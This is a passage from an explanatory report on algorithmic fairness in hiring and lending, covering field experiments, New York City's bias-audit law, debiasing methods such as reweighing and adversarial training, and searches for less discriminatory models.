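| Other, at that point | 2,400 | 20% | 1.5 | 21.5 |

The first model would select the others for interviews, while the second would select teachers. If the company keeps hiring 12% of the teachers it interviews, their bonus shrinks, and after about 300 interviews the second model goes back to the others. By then the company has made about 24 fewer hires than if it had interviewed the others. But if teachers have improved since the first 100, perhaps because more of them now learn to program, the company finds a good source of staff. The first model would not select another teacher, so it would keep using the old 12%.

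The bonus addresses selective labels by leading the company to interview different people, which provides the missing outcomes. Copying or buying more of the existing records can't provide them.

#### What the two models would have changed

Li and colleagues ran both models on the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, letting each choose as many people as the recruiters had.

| Chosen by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
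|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models appear to have been much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But the model without the bonus halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it.

The group shares are simple counts, but the two models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the people the models chose never had an interview. To estimate them, Li and colleagues took the interviewees each model would have chosen and gave more weight to those with résumés that recruiters seldom picked. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty people with a certain kind of résumé, each of those interviewees counted as twenty people.

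This reasoning fails if the recruiters could see a weakness that the data didn't record. But they never met the applicants, and they saw little beyond the résumé details in the dataset. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had useful information that the data lacked, the strict recruiters' choices should have turned out better, but they did not.

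Li and colleagues also compared rankings among only the people who were interviewed, so they did not have to guess how the others would have done. A model and a formula imitating the recruiters sometimes disagreed about who belonged in the top half. The company hired about 17% of the people whom only the model placed in the top half, and 6% to 7% of those whom only the formula placed there.

A third check used applicants who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, 8.5% of those the bonus model scored above the median got jobs, compared with 6.3% of those it scored below. For the model without the bonus, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Judging by the published standard errors, either difference could be due to chance. The models probably beat the recruiters, but the estimate that they would have nearly tripled the hiring rate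 is much less certain.

#### Hiding race and sex from the model

Both models used applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, which could be illegal in practice. When the researchers removed these inputs from the bonus model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants were the largest group, so being Asian had lowered their bonus. Without data on race, their less common schools and jobs made them look more unusual. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

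Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which made the model without the bonus select from each group in proportion to its share of applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They attribute the drop to the quota's rigid timing, since it applied to each batch of 100 applicants regardless of how strong the candidates in that batch were. The change in the group mix can't fully explain the drop, because only about 17% of the places moved between groups. Even if everyone displaced would have been hired and none of their replacements would have been, the rate would have fallen only to about 15%.

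#### What the company's records leave open

Li and colleagues didn't put either model into use, so the bonus model couldn't lead to any new interviews and could learn only from people whom both it and a recruiter had selected. Neither model showed signs of learning in the 2018 and 2019 data. The evidence that the bonus speeds up learning comes from simulations in which one group's quality changed. The bonus model detected the change sooner when Black applicants improved, and when minority applicants got worse, it selected far fewer of them.

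The label also depends on the managers who decide whom to hire. If they underrate women after interviews, both models learn to do the same, and the bonus only makes the models' estimates of the managers' preferences more precise. Performance ratings provide a reassuring but weak check on the label, because they were available for just 180 hires, all of whom had passed the same interviews. Among these hires, those the recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get a top rating, while the models' scores were weakly positively related to performance.

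### A coin flip between a model and recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in which a model's selections led to new interviews. A large company had trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications for software engineering jobs. Its inputs included education, previous employers and the words on the résumé, but generally not names or demographic data. Each application was labeled by whether the applicant got an offer, and applicants who were never interviewed counted as failures.

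About 40,000 people applied during the experiment, which lasted roughly a year. The model estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer then randomly selected half of the 800 for a guaranteed interview and left the rest to the recruiters. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

Without the interview guarantee, recruiters would have interviewed about half of the candidates the model rated highly. The guarantee added another 30%, whom the recruiters would have rejected, and the rest withdrew. Of the added candidates, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom the recruiters also chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they wrote and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity, although colleagues reviewed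 each contribution.

Cowgill writes that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, people without referrals and graduates of less selective colleges. The 2020 draft gives no figures for these groups. The experiment never denied anyone an interview, so it doesn't directly show who would lose out if the model replaced the recruiters.

Recruiters who knew the model's choice agreed with it for 85% of the candidates who hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60% when recruiters didn't know it. An employer that relies on recruiters to catch a model's mistakes should therefore ask for their opinion before showing them the score.

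#### When biased decisions can train a better model

Cowgill argues that a model trained on recruiters' decisions could improve on them because recruiters are inconsistent. If they sometimes interview people they would usually reject, because of their mood or who happens to read the résumé, the records include how those people do.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview, one with an unusual background and one with a standard background. Unusual candidates pass the interview 60% of the time and standard ones 30%, and those who pass get offers. The recruiter is biased and picks the unusual candidate only 40% of the time, so the records show offers for 24% of all unusual candidates and 18% of all standard ones. A model trained on these records always picks the unusual candidate, and 60% of its choices pass, compared with 42% of the recruiter's.

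Now suppose the recruiter picks the unusual candidate only 20% of the time. The records show offers for 12% of unusual candidates and 24% of standard ones, so the model always picks the standard one. Only 30% of its choices pass, compared with 36% of the recruiter's. Automation makes this biased process worse because the model never picks the unusual candidate, while the recruiter occasionally does by luck. The model improves on the recruiter only if the recruiter picks the unusual candidate more than a third of the time.

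That threshold exists because the label counts people without interviews as failures. In data limited to interviewees, which Li and colleagues used to train their models, the pass rates would be 60% and 30% in both cases if the recruiter's exceptions were random. A model would still need enough exceptions to estimate those rates reliably. Cowgill (2019) adds in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that experts may supply worse training data than other recruiters if their choices are too consistent.

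Inconsistent recruiters can't correct for interviewers who misjudge people. If interviewers wrongly fail more than half of the unusual candidates who deserve to pass, their recorded pass rate drops below 30%. The model will then prefer standard candidates, even if the recruiter picks candidates at random.

Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights alone. A model can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalised it more. Similarly, the penalty for the word "women's" was a fault in Amazon's model, but it is impossible to tell whether women would have done better or worse with the model than with recruiters without knowing how recruiters treated the same résumés.

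#### Trials of AI assessments

Other field experiments have tested AI tools that assess applicants and pass scores to people. Mallory Avery and co-authors found that the gap between men's and women's application completion rates was smaller when AI was part of the assessment. Evaluators who didn't see AI scores rated women lower than men, and showing evaluators the scores closed this rating gap. Only a tool substantially biased against women would have left the employer with fewer women than it had without AI.

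*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, describes an experiment with interviews that applicants complete without a live interviewer. The researchers followed the applicants' later careers and found that the AI assessment predicted success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did. Later employment is a useful check because it doesn't depend on one company's managers. But other employers may have the same prejudices as those managers, in which case a model that predicts their decisions well will reproduce those prejudices.

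### New York City's published audits

Most employers don't run field trials of their hiring algorithms, but New York City makes some of them publish statistics. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent "bias audit" within the past year, and must post a summary of the audit on its website.

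The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the adverse impact ratio. For a tool that scores them, the ratio uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the acceptance rate. The law sets no minimum ratio.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116 in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, some of which were software vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The law doesn't always cover such software, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers theirs. A missing audit could therefore mean that an employer is breaking the law or that it has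 no tool the law covers, a problem that gave *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts audits under the law and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the department had found one. The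 department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, the comptroller noted in an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

#### How the ratio can mislead

Just over half of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths mark. The other audits may have missed such ratios, because 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the employer doesn't know the sex of 30 more applicants. If all 30 are women whom the tool rejected, the ratio is 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same group mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

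Comparing scores at the median can also miss a large difference among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. Employers set their own cutoffs, but auditors don't have to use them.

The audit does not have to use data from the employer's own applicants. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data when there are too few records. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some of those the auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random.

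Even a complete audit of the right applicants at the right cutoff would not examine proxies or labels. A résumé screener could penalise career gaps, which are more common among women, and reward a degree that more women than men hold. If the two effects cancel out, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1, but the screener still rejects capable women because of their career gaps.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a screener selects the people who would do the job well. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group would be good employees. A screener selects 50 men and 50 women, so its ratio is 1. The men it selects include 40 of the 50 good male candidates. For the women, whose past supervisors' ratings were unreliable, it does no better than chance and selects only 25 of the 50 good candidates. The equal opportunity gap is therefore 30 percentage points (80% versus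 50%), which the published audit would not show.

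## Tests of debiasing methods

A lender or employer that finds a large difference between groups can collect better data or try to correct its model with the data it has. The second approach, called debiasing, changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce the measured difference. Debiasing adds no new facts about applicants, so its effect depends on which fault caused the difference.

### Reweighing past borrowers

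Reweighing changes how much each past borrower counts when the lender trains its model. A borrower in group g with outcome y gets the weight

weight = (share of borrowers in g × share with outcome y) / share in g with outcome y

The numerator is the share of borrowers who would have both characteristics if the outcome were unrelated to the group. In the savings example, each group has 1,000 members and 220 of the 2,000 borrowers default, so an even split would put 110 defaulters in each group.

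| Group | Outcome | Borrowers | Number in an even split | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 920 | 890 | 0.967 |
| A | defaulted | 80 | 110 | 1.375 |
| B | repaid | 860 | 890 | 1.035 |
| B | defaulted | 140 | 110 | 0.786 |

In the weighted records, both groups have a default rate of 11%. The lender has to know each past borrower's group, but not each new applicant's. The method assumes that the two groups should have the same default rate, which suits a lender that thinks the recorded difference is an error or something it shouldn't act on.

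If the lender knows only the postal area, reweighing gives everyone a score of 11%, as Pope and Sydnor's correction did. If the lender also knows savings, high savers score between 4.9% and 6.6%, depending on their area, and low savers between 16.8% and 22.0%. With a cutoff of 10%, reweighing then changes no decisions, and the lender still refuses 60% of B and 20% of A. Equal default rates in the training data therefore don't guarantee equal decisions.

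Reweighing does more when the labels are wrong. When staff recorded a fifth of B's repaid loans as defaults, the model scored high savers at 7.1% in the North and 17.7% in the South, although their true risk was the same. Reweighing changed these scores to 13.1% and 14.0%. If the lender raises its cutoff to 15% to allow for the inflated records, the uncorrected model still refuses high savers in the South, but the reweighed model accepts them and makes the same decisions as a model with correct labels. It does so even though reweighing assumes that both groups default at the same rate, and B actually defaults more often. If the lender kept its cutoff at 10%, however, the reweighed model would refuse everyone.

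### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training changes what the model minimises. One model estimates the risk of default, and a second model, the adversary, estimates each borrower's group from the first model's score. The training program adjusts the first model to minimise

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

It then adjusts the adversary to guess better, and repeats the two steps many times. The lender chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy it will give up to make the groups harder to tell apart. If the adversary does no better than chance, the scores carry no information about group membership, and any cutoff accepts about the same share of each group. To reduce the equal opportunity gap instead, the lender can train the adversary only on borrowers who repaid. Like reweighing, the method needs group membership only for past borrowers.

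The penalty applies to any information in a score that reveals the group, whether or not there is a good reason to include it. In the savings example, 75% of low savers belong to B and 67% of high savers belong to A, so an adversary can predict the group fairly well from scores of 20% and 5%. A large λ would push those two scores together, although savings are the only thing in the example that affects default. ACPR (2026), the French banking supervisor, notes that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, and that identifying discrimination requires a judgement about context. The lender makes that judgement by choosing λ, because the penalty does not include it.

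### A separate cutoff for each group

A lender can also keep the model unchanged and give each group its own cutoff. This equalises whatever measure the lender chooses, at least on past data, but it assumes that the scores and labels are right. The lender must also know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and US law generally forbids it to act on that information.

In the savings example, the model accepts 83% of the good borrowers in A and 44% of those in B. Correcting this by raising the rate in B to 83% would require the lender to accept 413 of the 600 low savers in B, chosen by lottery because they all have the same score. About 83 of them would default. A lender with a cutoff of 10% might earn $1,000 on a repaid loan and lose $9,000 on a default. Its loans to high savers bring in $600,000, and the 413 extra loans would lose $413,000 of that. It would also refuse every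 low saver in A while accepting most of those in B.

A milder version, reject-option adjustment, changes only decisions near the cutoff, approving applicants from the disadvantaged group and rejecting those from the other group. The lender is least certain about these applicants, so each change costs it less.

### Results from a Southern European lender

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested these methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2026 and later in the journal *Risks*. The ordinary models did not use sensitive attributes. The adverse impact ratios are for a disadvantaged group that Alcarva defined by both ethnicity and social position.

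| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points below its baseline | 0.85 |
| With adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network ranked borrowers better than the logistic regression but treated the groups less equally, much as machine learning did in Fuster and colleagues' mortgage data. Both corrections raised the ratio above four-fifths. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

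The reweighed model's AUC depends on which baseline the 1.1-point drop is measured from, and Alcarva's abstract does not identify it. If the baseline is the logistic regression, the reweighed model has an AUC of 0.723 and is less accurate than every other model in the table. If it is the neural network, the AUC is 0.781, and reweighing beats adversarial training on both measures. Adversarial training normally starts from a neural network, and its AUC was 2.7 points lower than that of the neural network in the table.

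Whatever the baseline was, the adversarial model was more accurate and less unequal than the plain logistic regression. A lender that still uses logistic regression could have improved both accuracy and equality by switching. But a good part of that gain comes from the better algorithm, and a lender that already had the neural network would have lost accuracy by applying the correction.

AUC is also a rough guide to cost, because it averages over every possible cutoff, while a lender uses only one. A one-point drop could come entirely from applicants the lender would refuse anyway, or from those nearest the cutoff, where it affects profits most.

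### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Deleting a proxy also deletes whatever the input predicts for legitimate reasons. A long credit history, for instance, helps to predict repayment but also reveals that someone is not young. Sharma suggests trimming such a value so that it no longer gives away the applicant's age, and generalises the idea into an automatic adjuster:

adjusted input = original input + correction computed from the other inputs

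The training program searches for small corrections that reduce the input's proxy capacity, the extent to which the input reveals group membership. Group membership data is needed for training but not for scoring.

In simulated data, Sharma's strongest proxies raised a model's AUC by 4.2 to 5.1 points when they were also strong predictors. Removing them loses all of that gain. The adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of it and passed Sharma's proxy test. When the proxies were weaker predictors, the adjusted versions kept 39% to 137% of the gain, a wide range mostly because such small gains are noisy.

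A second test used Californian census records to predict whether income exceeded $50,000. Education counted as a proxy for one racial category, "some other race", which made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education cut the category's highest share from 29% to 16% and preserved about three quarters of the accuracy that removing education would lose. Adding random noise to education until the share fell to 20% eliminated its predictive value.

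These tests don't check whether the lending model can undo the adjuster's correction. The adjuster computes the correction from other inputs that the model also has, so a flexible enough model could work it out, subtract it and recover the original value. A proxy test on the adjusted input alone would not detect this. Such recovery may be one reason accuracy falls so little. Sharma's main results concern proxy capacity and accuracy, so they don't show whether a lender would accept more members of the group.

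In *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, Lam (2024) keeps the input as it is, controls for race during training, and then scores every applicant as if they were white. This is close to Pope and Sydnor's correction, which enters the population average for race instead. Lam adds that the lender should drop inputs with no plausible effect on creditworthiness, such as taste in music, and values that hardly occur in one of the groups, such as attendance at a historically Black college. So few white applicants attended one that no model can separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. A larger dataset would help only if it contained many more white applicants who attended those colleges.

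### Recovering real mortgage decisions

Nobody can tell from ordinary loan records whether a corrected model has moved towards the right decisions or merely towards equal ones. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the records. Tenev, an economist at the US bank regulator OCC, took 2,067,993 mortgage applications from 2018 and randomly changed approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate had doubled, from 9.5% to about 19%. The goal was to recover the original decisions from the altered ones.

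Tenev trained a machine-learning model on the damaged decisions without the ethnicity column and compared it with three corrections. The first penalized association between the predictions and ethnicity. The second adapted Pope and Sydnor's averaging. The third, Tenev's own, approved an applicant if the full model would approve someone with the same finances from either group. He set the cutoffs so that each method would deny 7.2% of all applicants, the same share as in the damaged data.

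| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Others denied | AUC against the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favourable group | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Damaged decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |

Leaving out ethnicity removed only about a fifth of the planted increase, because the model could still reproduce most of the bias from each applicant's county, property type and finances. Averaging removed nearly three fifths of the increase.

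The penalty came closest to the original denial rate, but partly because of its errors. It identified the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had denied, and it denied more of the non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved than any other method did. A lender that judged the methods by the gap in denial rates would have picked the penalty. AUC was almost the same for averaging and for leaving ethnicity out (0.785 and 0.784), although leaving ethnicity out led to many more denials of Hispanic applicants. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so the order of the close results is uncertain.

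#### Bias that runs through location

Tenev then placed the same number of false denials among applicants in the census tracts with the highest Hispanic or Latino share instead. This resembles redlining, and it also affected some non-Hispanic applicants in those tracts.

The most-favourable-group method now failed to correct about two thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants. It looks for a similar applicant from another group who got a loan, but in these neighbourhoods members of every group had been refused. Averaging did much better, but only because Tenev averaged over counties as well as ethnicity. A lender would have to suspect in advance that location was a source of bias, and averaging over it also discards legitimate information about local conditions, such as a factory closure.

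The labels in this experiment were loan officers' decisions, so the results apply most directly to models that imitate human decisions, as many hiring models do. The results suggest that choosing a correction requires some knowledge of how the bias got into the records, because a lender whose staff misjudged individuals needs a different remedy from one whose staff avoided a district.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

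Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. Suppose two models each refuse ten good borrowers, and eight of the ten belong to group B under the first model but only five under the second. The lender loses the same amount with either, so it can choose the second at no extra cost. American lawyers call such a model a "less discriminatory alternative", which computer scientists have adapted to "less discriminatory algorithm". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost certainly find one with some effort, provided its current model is not already as accurate as possible.

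In the savings example, the lender that knows savings already makes the best decisions its inputs allow, so accepting more applicants from B would cost it money. A search helps a lender whose model could make better use of its inputs, which describes nearly all real lenders, but it can't supply a missing input.

#### What lenders do

In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American consumer finance. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their firms dropped one input at a time and retrained the model. A few firms generated thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

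Many interviewees said their firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy. One recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Two pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance drift by several per cent before retraining it. Business managers could also overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk.

Many firms also keep group data from the people who build the models, so that nobody can use race as an input. An engineer may hear that a model has failed its fairness test without seeing the analysis, and so have little idea what to change. Some firms let modellers query an automatic bias checker but limit the number of queries, for fear that modellers could work out applicants' race from the answers. Dropping one input at a time works poorly when many inputs carry the same information, but such a firm can do it and explain it to a regulator.

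#### An exhaustive search

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, wrote a program that searches for the best linear model instead of trying candidates. It chooses the weights that minimise the gap between two groups in the share of good applicants refused. The new model may not refuse a larger share of good applicants overall than the old one, or accept a larger share of defaulters. The program records whether the model's decision on each applicant is a mistake, and an optimiser searches the combinations. If it finishes, it either produces the least discriminatory linear model or proves that no linear model meets these conditions.

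Each of 18 audits, covering three datasets, two types of starting model and three economic scenarios, found a fairer model. Among good applicants in credit data from the scoring company FICO, a logistic regression refused those with thin files 13.9 percentage points more often than the rest. The fairer model cut that gap to 3.3 points and made slightly fewer wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

These results are for the data the program searched. When Gillis and colleagues tested the models on people outside that data, the gains held in 15 of the 18 audits. The German credit data show why this check is necessary. The search there used about 200 applicants with 56 inputs and cut the share of good applicants refused from 36% to zero, an improvement so large that it almost certainly reflects the peculiarities of those 200 people. In the income data, the original gap was usually below one point,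 so there was little to gain.

#### Whether the gains hold on new applicants

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* why a fairer result on existing data proves little. A rule could accept only the people who repaid in a lender's old records and accept everyone in its newer ones. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and treat groups equally on the newer ones, but it would be useless because it can't predict who will repay. They conclude that a court would have to consider how a proposed model is likely to perform in future, partly by asking whether it is reasonably simple. Later records can't fully show how well the model performs, because they include repayment outcomes only for applicants who received loans, a problem known as selective labels.

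Researchers tested a search that most firms could run. They trained up to 100 similar models, each on a random resample of the data or with a different random starting point, and picked the one with the smallest gap in acceptance rates on a second set of people. They then measured the chosen model's gap on a third set. On the Adult income data, it was smaller than the average model's by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more useful to the firm, while the logistic regression became less useful.

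On the German credit data, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The model that looked fairest among 100 was the fairest on new people between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick. On Adult, which is more than thirty times as large, it was the fairest 30% to 73% of the time. A firm that runs the search on a thousand records can't tell which of its candidate models is really better.

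In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on samples of 3,000 people. Among models of the same type trained on the same dataset, the gap in acceptance rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each further one improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point. The paper also gives a stopping rule that puts an upper bound on the likely gain from training one more model, so that a firm can show a court that it searched long enough. Computing for the whole experiment cost roughly $165.

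Real lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to differ less from one another, which would leave less to gain from retraining with a new random starting point. A large bank would then have to vary other things as well, such as the inputs. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes also comparing different types of model, using mortgage lending as its case.

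#### How much a search could achieve in principle

Laufer and colleagues also calculated when equal acceptance rates must cost a lender something. They define a model's usefulness as the share of good applicants it accepts minus λ times the share of defaulters it accepts. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, a model with equal acceptance rates can be as useful as the current one as long as the current one's usefulness is no higher than

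1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λn₂ / n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates. In the savings example with λ = 1, this ceiling is 0.966. A perfect model would accept 920 members of A and 860 of B, and the way to equalise the rates with the least loss of performance is to refuse 60 good borrowers in A, or 3.4% of all good borrowers.

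The lender's model accepts 64% of good borrowers and 27% of defaulters, so its usefulness is only 0.37, and the theorem guarantees that an equally useful rule with no gap exists. But as Laufer and colleagues also note, nobody could write that rule down without knowing in advance who will default. The calculation shows that different repayment rates do not always force a lender to choose between profit and equality, but it does not help find the better model with the inputs a lender has.

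### Correcting towards the wrong target

Except for removing an input, these methods rely on recorded outcomes, recorded groups or both, and errors in either can make a correction look successful when it isn't. Suppose 100 members of group B would repay, but staff recorded the 40 with irregular wages as defaulters because they often paid late. A model trained on these records refuses those 40 and accepts the other 60, who are the only good borrowers in B according to the records. If the model also accepts everyone in group A who would repay, the measured equal opportunity gap is zero but the true gap is 40 percentage points, and a lender that minimised the measured gap would make no further correction.

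Random errors distort this measure less. When staff misrecorded a fifth of B's repaid loans at random, the equal opportunity gap computed from the faulty records was still 57 points, the correct figure, because the repayers who remained in the records were typical of all repayers. The adverse impact ratio doesn't use outcomes, so errors in recording them can't affect it, but it also can't show whether a refusal was mistaken or justified.

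Black and colleagues describe one institution that treats a model as low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group match the historical ones. This check is sensible if the historical rates are accurate, but if they aren't, a match means the model has learned their errors.

#### Guessed and missing groups

A lender that has to guess applicants' race can correct decisions for the wrong people. Suppose the lender in the savings example treats everyone in the South as B and everyone in the North as A, then offers loans by lottery to low savers in the South until both areas have a 72% acceptance rate. Its records now show equal acceptance rates for the two groups, but it actually accepts 82% of A and 62% of B. The correction halves the gap but does not help the 120 low savers from B who live in the North.

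*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. The lender's risk scores were miscalibrated, and fixing them would have required using race and gender as inputs, which fair-lending law forbids. It would also presumably have raised prices for Black borrowers, so making the scores more accurate would have conflicted with making prices more equal.

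#### Groups within groups

A debiasing method equalises outcomes only across the groups it is given. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model accepts 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants. Separate checks by race and by sex would show no disparity, even though the model accepts Black women only two thirds as often as Black men.

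Testing every combination requires many more records, because each subgroup is smaller than the groups it belongs to. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms mostly test for race and sex and have little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seem content. A correction can therefore shift refusals from a group the firm measures to one it doesn't, such as older applicants, without anyone noticing.

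### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

Lending to more people in a group can leave that group worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues analysed this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model in which a default lowers a borrower's credit score by more than repayment raises it. In one simulation, the score rose by 75 points or fell by 150, so a loan improved the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment was above two thirds. A profit-seeking lender usually requires a chance well above that, because defaults are expensive for it too. A rule that requires equal acceptance rates can lead it to lend to applicants whose chance is below two thirds.

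In the savings example, separate cutoffs led to 413 extra loans to low savers in B, who have an 80% chance of repaying. On Liu and colleagues' figures, these borrowers' credit scores would rise by an average of 30 points, although the 83 expected to default would lose 150 points each. If a default instead cost a borrower the equivalent of 400 points, perhaps because it meant losing a house, the group would lose an average of 20 points. Whether the correction helps B therefore depends on how much a default harms a borrower, which no fairness measure includes. The lender would lose money on these loans in either case.

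Tenev makes a similar point about mortgages, where a loan that someone can't repay may be worse than a refusal. Hiring carries a roughly similar risk, since someone who fails in a new job may have left a secure one to take it.

### Whether an imperfect correction is better than none

Defenders of debiasing can accept all these limits and reply that the uncorrected model has the same faulty labels and missing groups. Several results support this reply. In Tenev's first experiment, averaging over groups brought the denial rate for Hispanic applicants much closer to the rate in the original decisions, with no loss of accuracy by the measure used. In the savings example with wrong labels, reweighing cut the score gap between equally safe borrowers from 10.6 points to less than one, even though its assumption about the groups was false. Liu and colleagues found that fairness requirements are more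 likely to help a group when the lender has been underestimating how reliably that group's members repay.

The reply is weaker when the direction of the errors in the records is unknown. Reweighing assumes that the difference between the groups is an error. If the difference is real and the inputs explain it, reweighing may do almost nothing, and a strong penalty or separate cutoffs can lead to loans for people who are likely to default. The experiment with location shows that a correction can also fail because it targets the wrong route.

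Checking a small sample of payment histories can expose wrong labels and also lets a lender compare the two models. In the example with wrong labels, 100 checked loans to high savers in the South would show a default rate of around 5%. Both models' estimates would be clearly wrong. The uncorrected model estimates 17.7%, and the reweighed model estimates 14.0%, which is closer but still nearly three times the checked rate.

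## Lawsuits, settlements and the legal limits on fixing a model

A lender or employer may know which correction its model needs but lack the data to make it, or the correction may be illegal. Lawsuits show both problems. They also give outsiders a rare look at how companies built their models, although much of the material in court papers is one side's accusations, and companies usually settle without admitting anything. None of the three cases below has led to a finding that a model discriminated.

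### A student lender and its applicants' colleges

Earnest, which mainly makes and refinances student loans, settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

The main dispute was over the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults at each college. Until September 2017, this rate counted towards an applicant's refinancing score. In the settlement agreement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the attorney general alleged that using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

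A college's default rate measures how other borrowers repaid their loans. A lender that uses it will give different scores to two nurses with the same income, savings and payment record if 12% of borrowers from one nurse's college defaulted and 3% from the other's. The lender in the savings example similarly scored everyone in the South at 12.8%. People who refinance a student loan have often been repaying it for some time, so their own payments are a more direct measure of their credit risk.

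Earnest's staff chose this proxy themselves; it was not picked out by a training program. The refinancing model was then a scorecard, a list of inputs and weights that staff expected to predict default. The office alleged that until 2018, underwriters could also override the model's decisions and prices, and that Earnest had no written policy for exceptions and did not routinely record them. For instance, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

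The office alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate these refinancing decisions. If so, the model's training labels were the decisions made by the scorecard and the staff, and more records of those decisions would only have helped the model imitate them more exactly.

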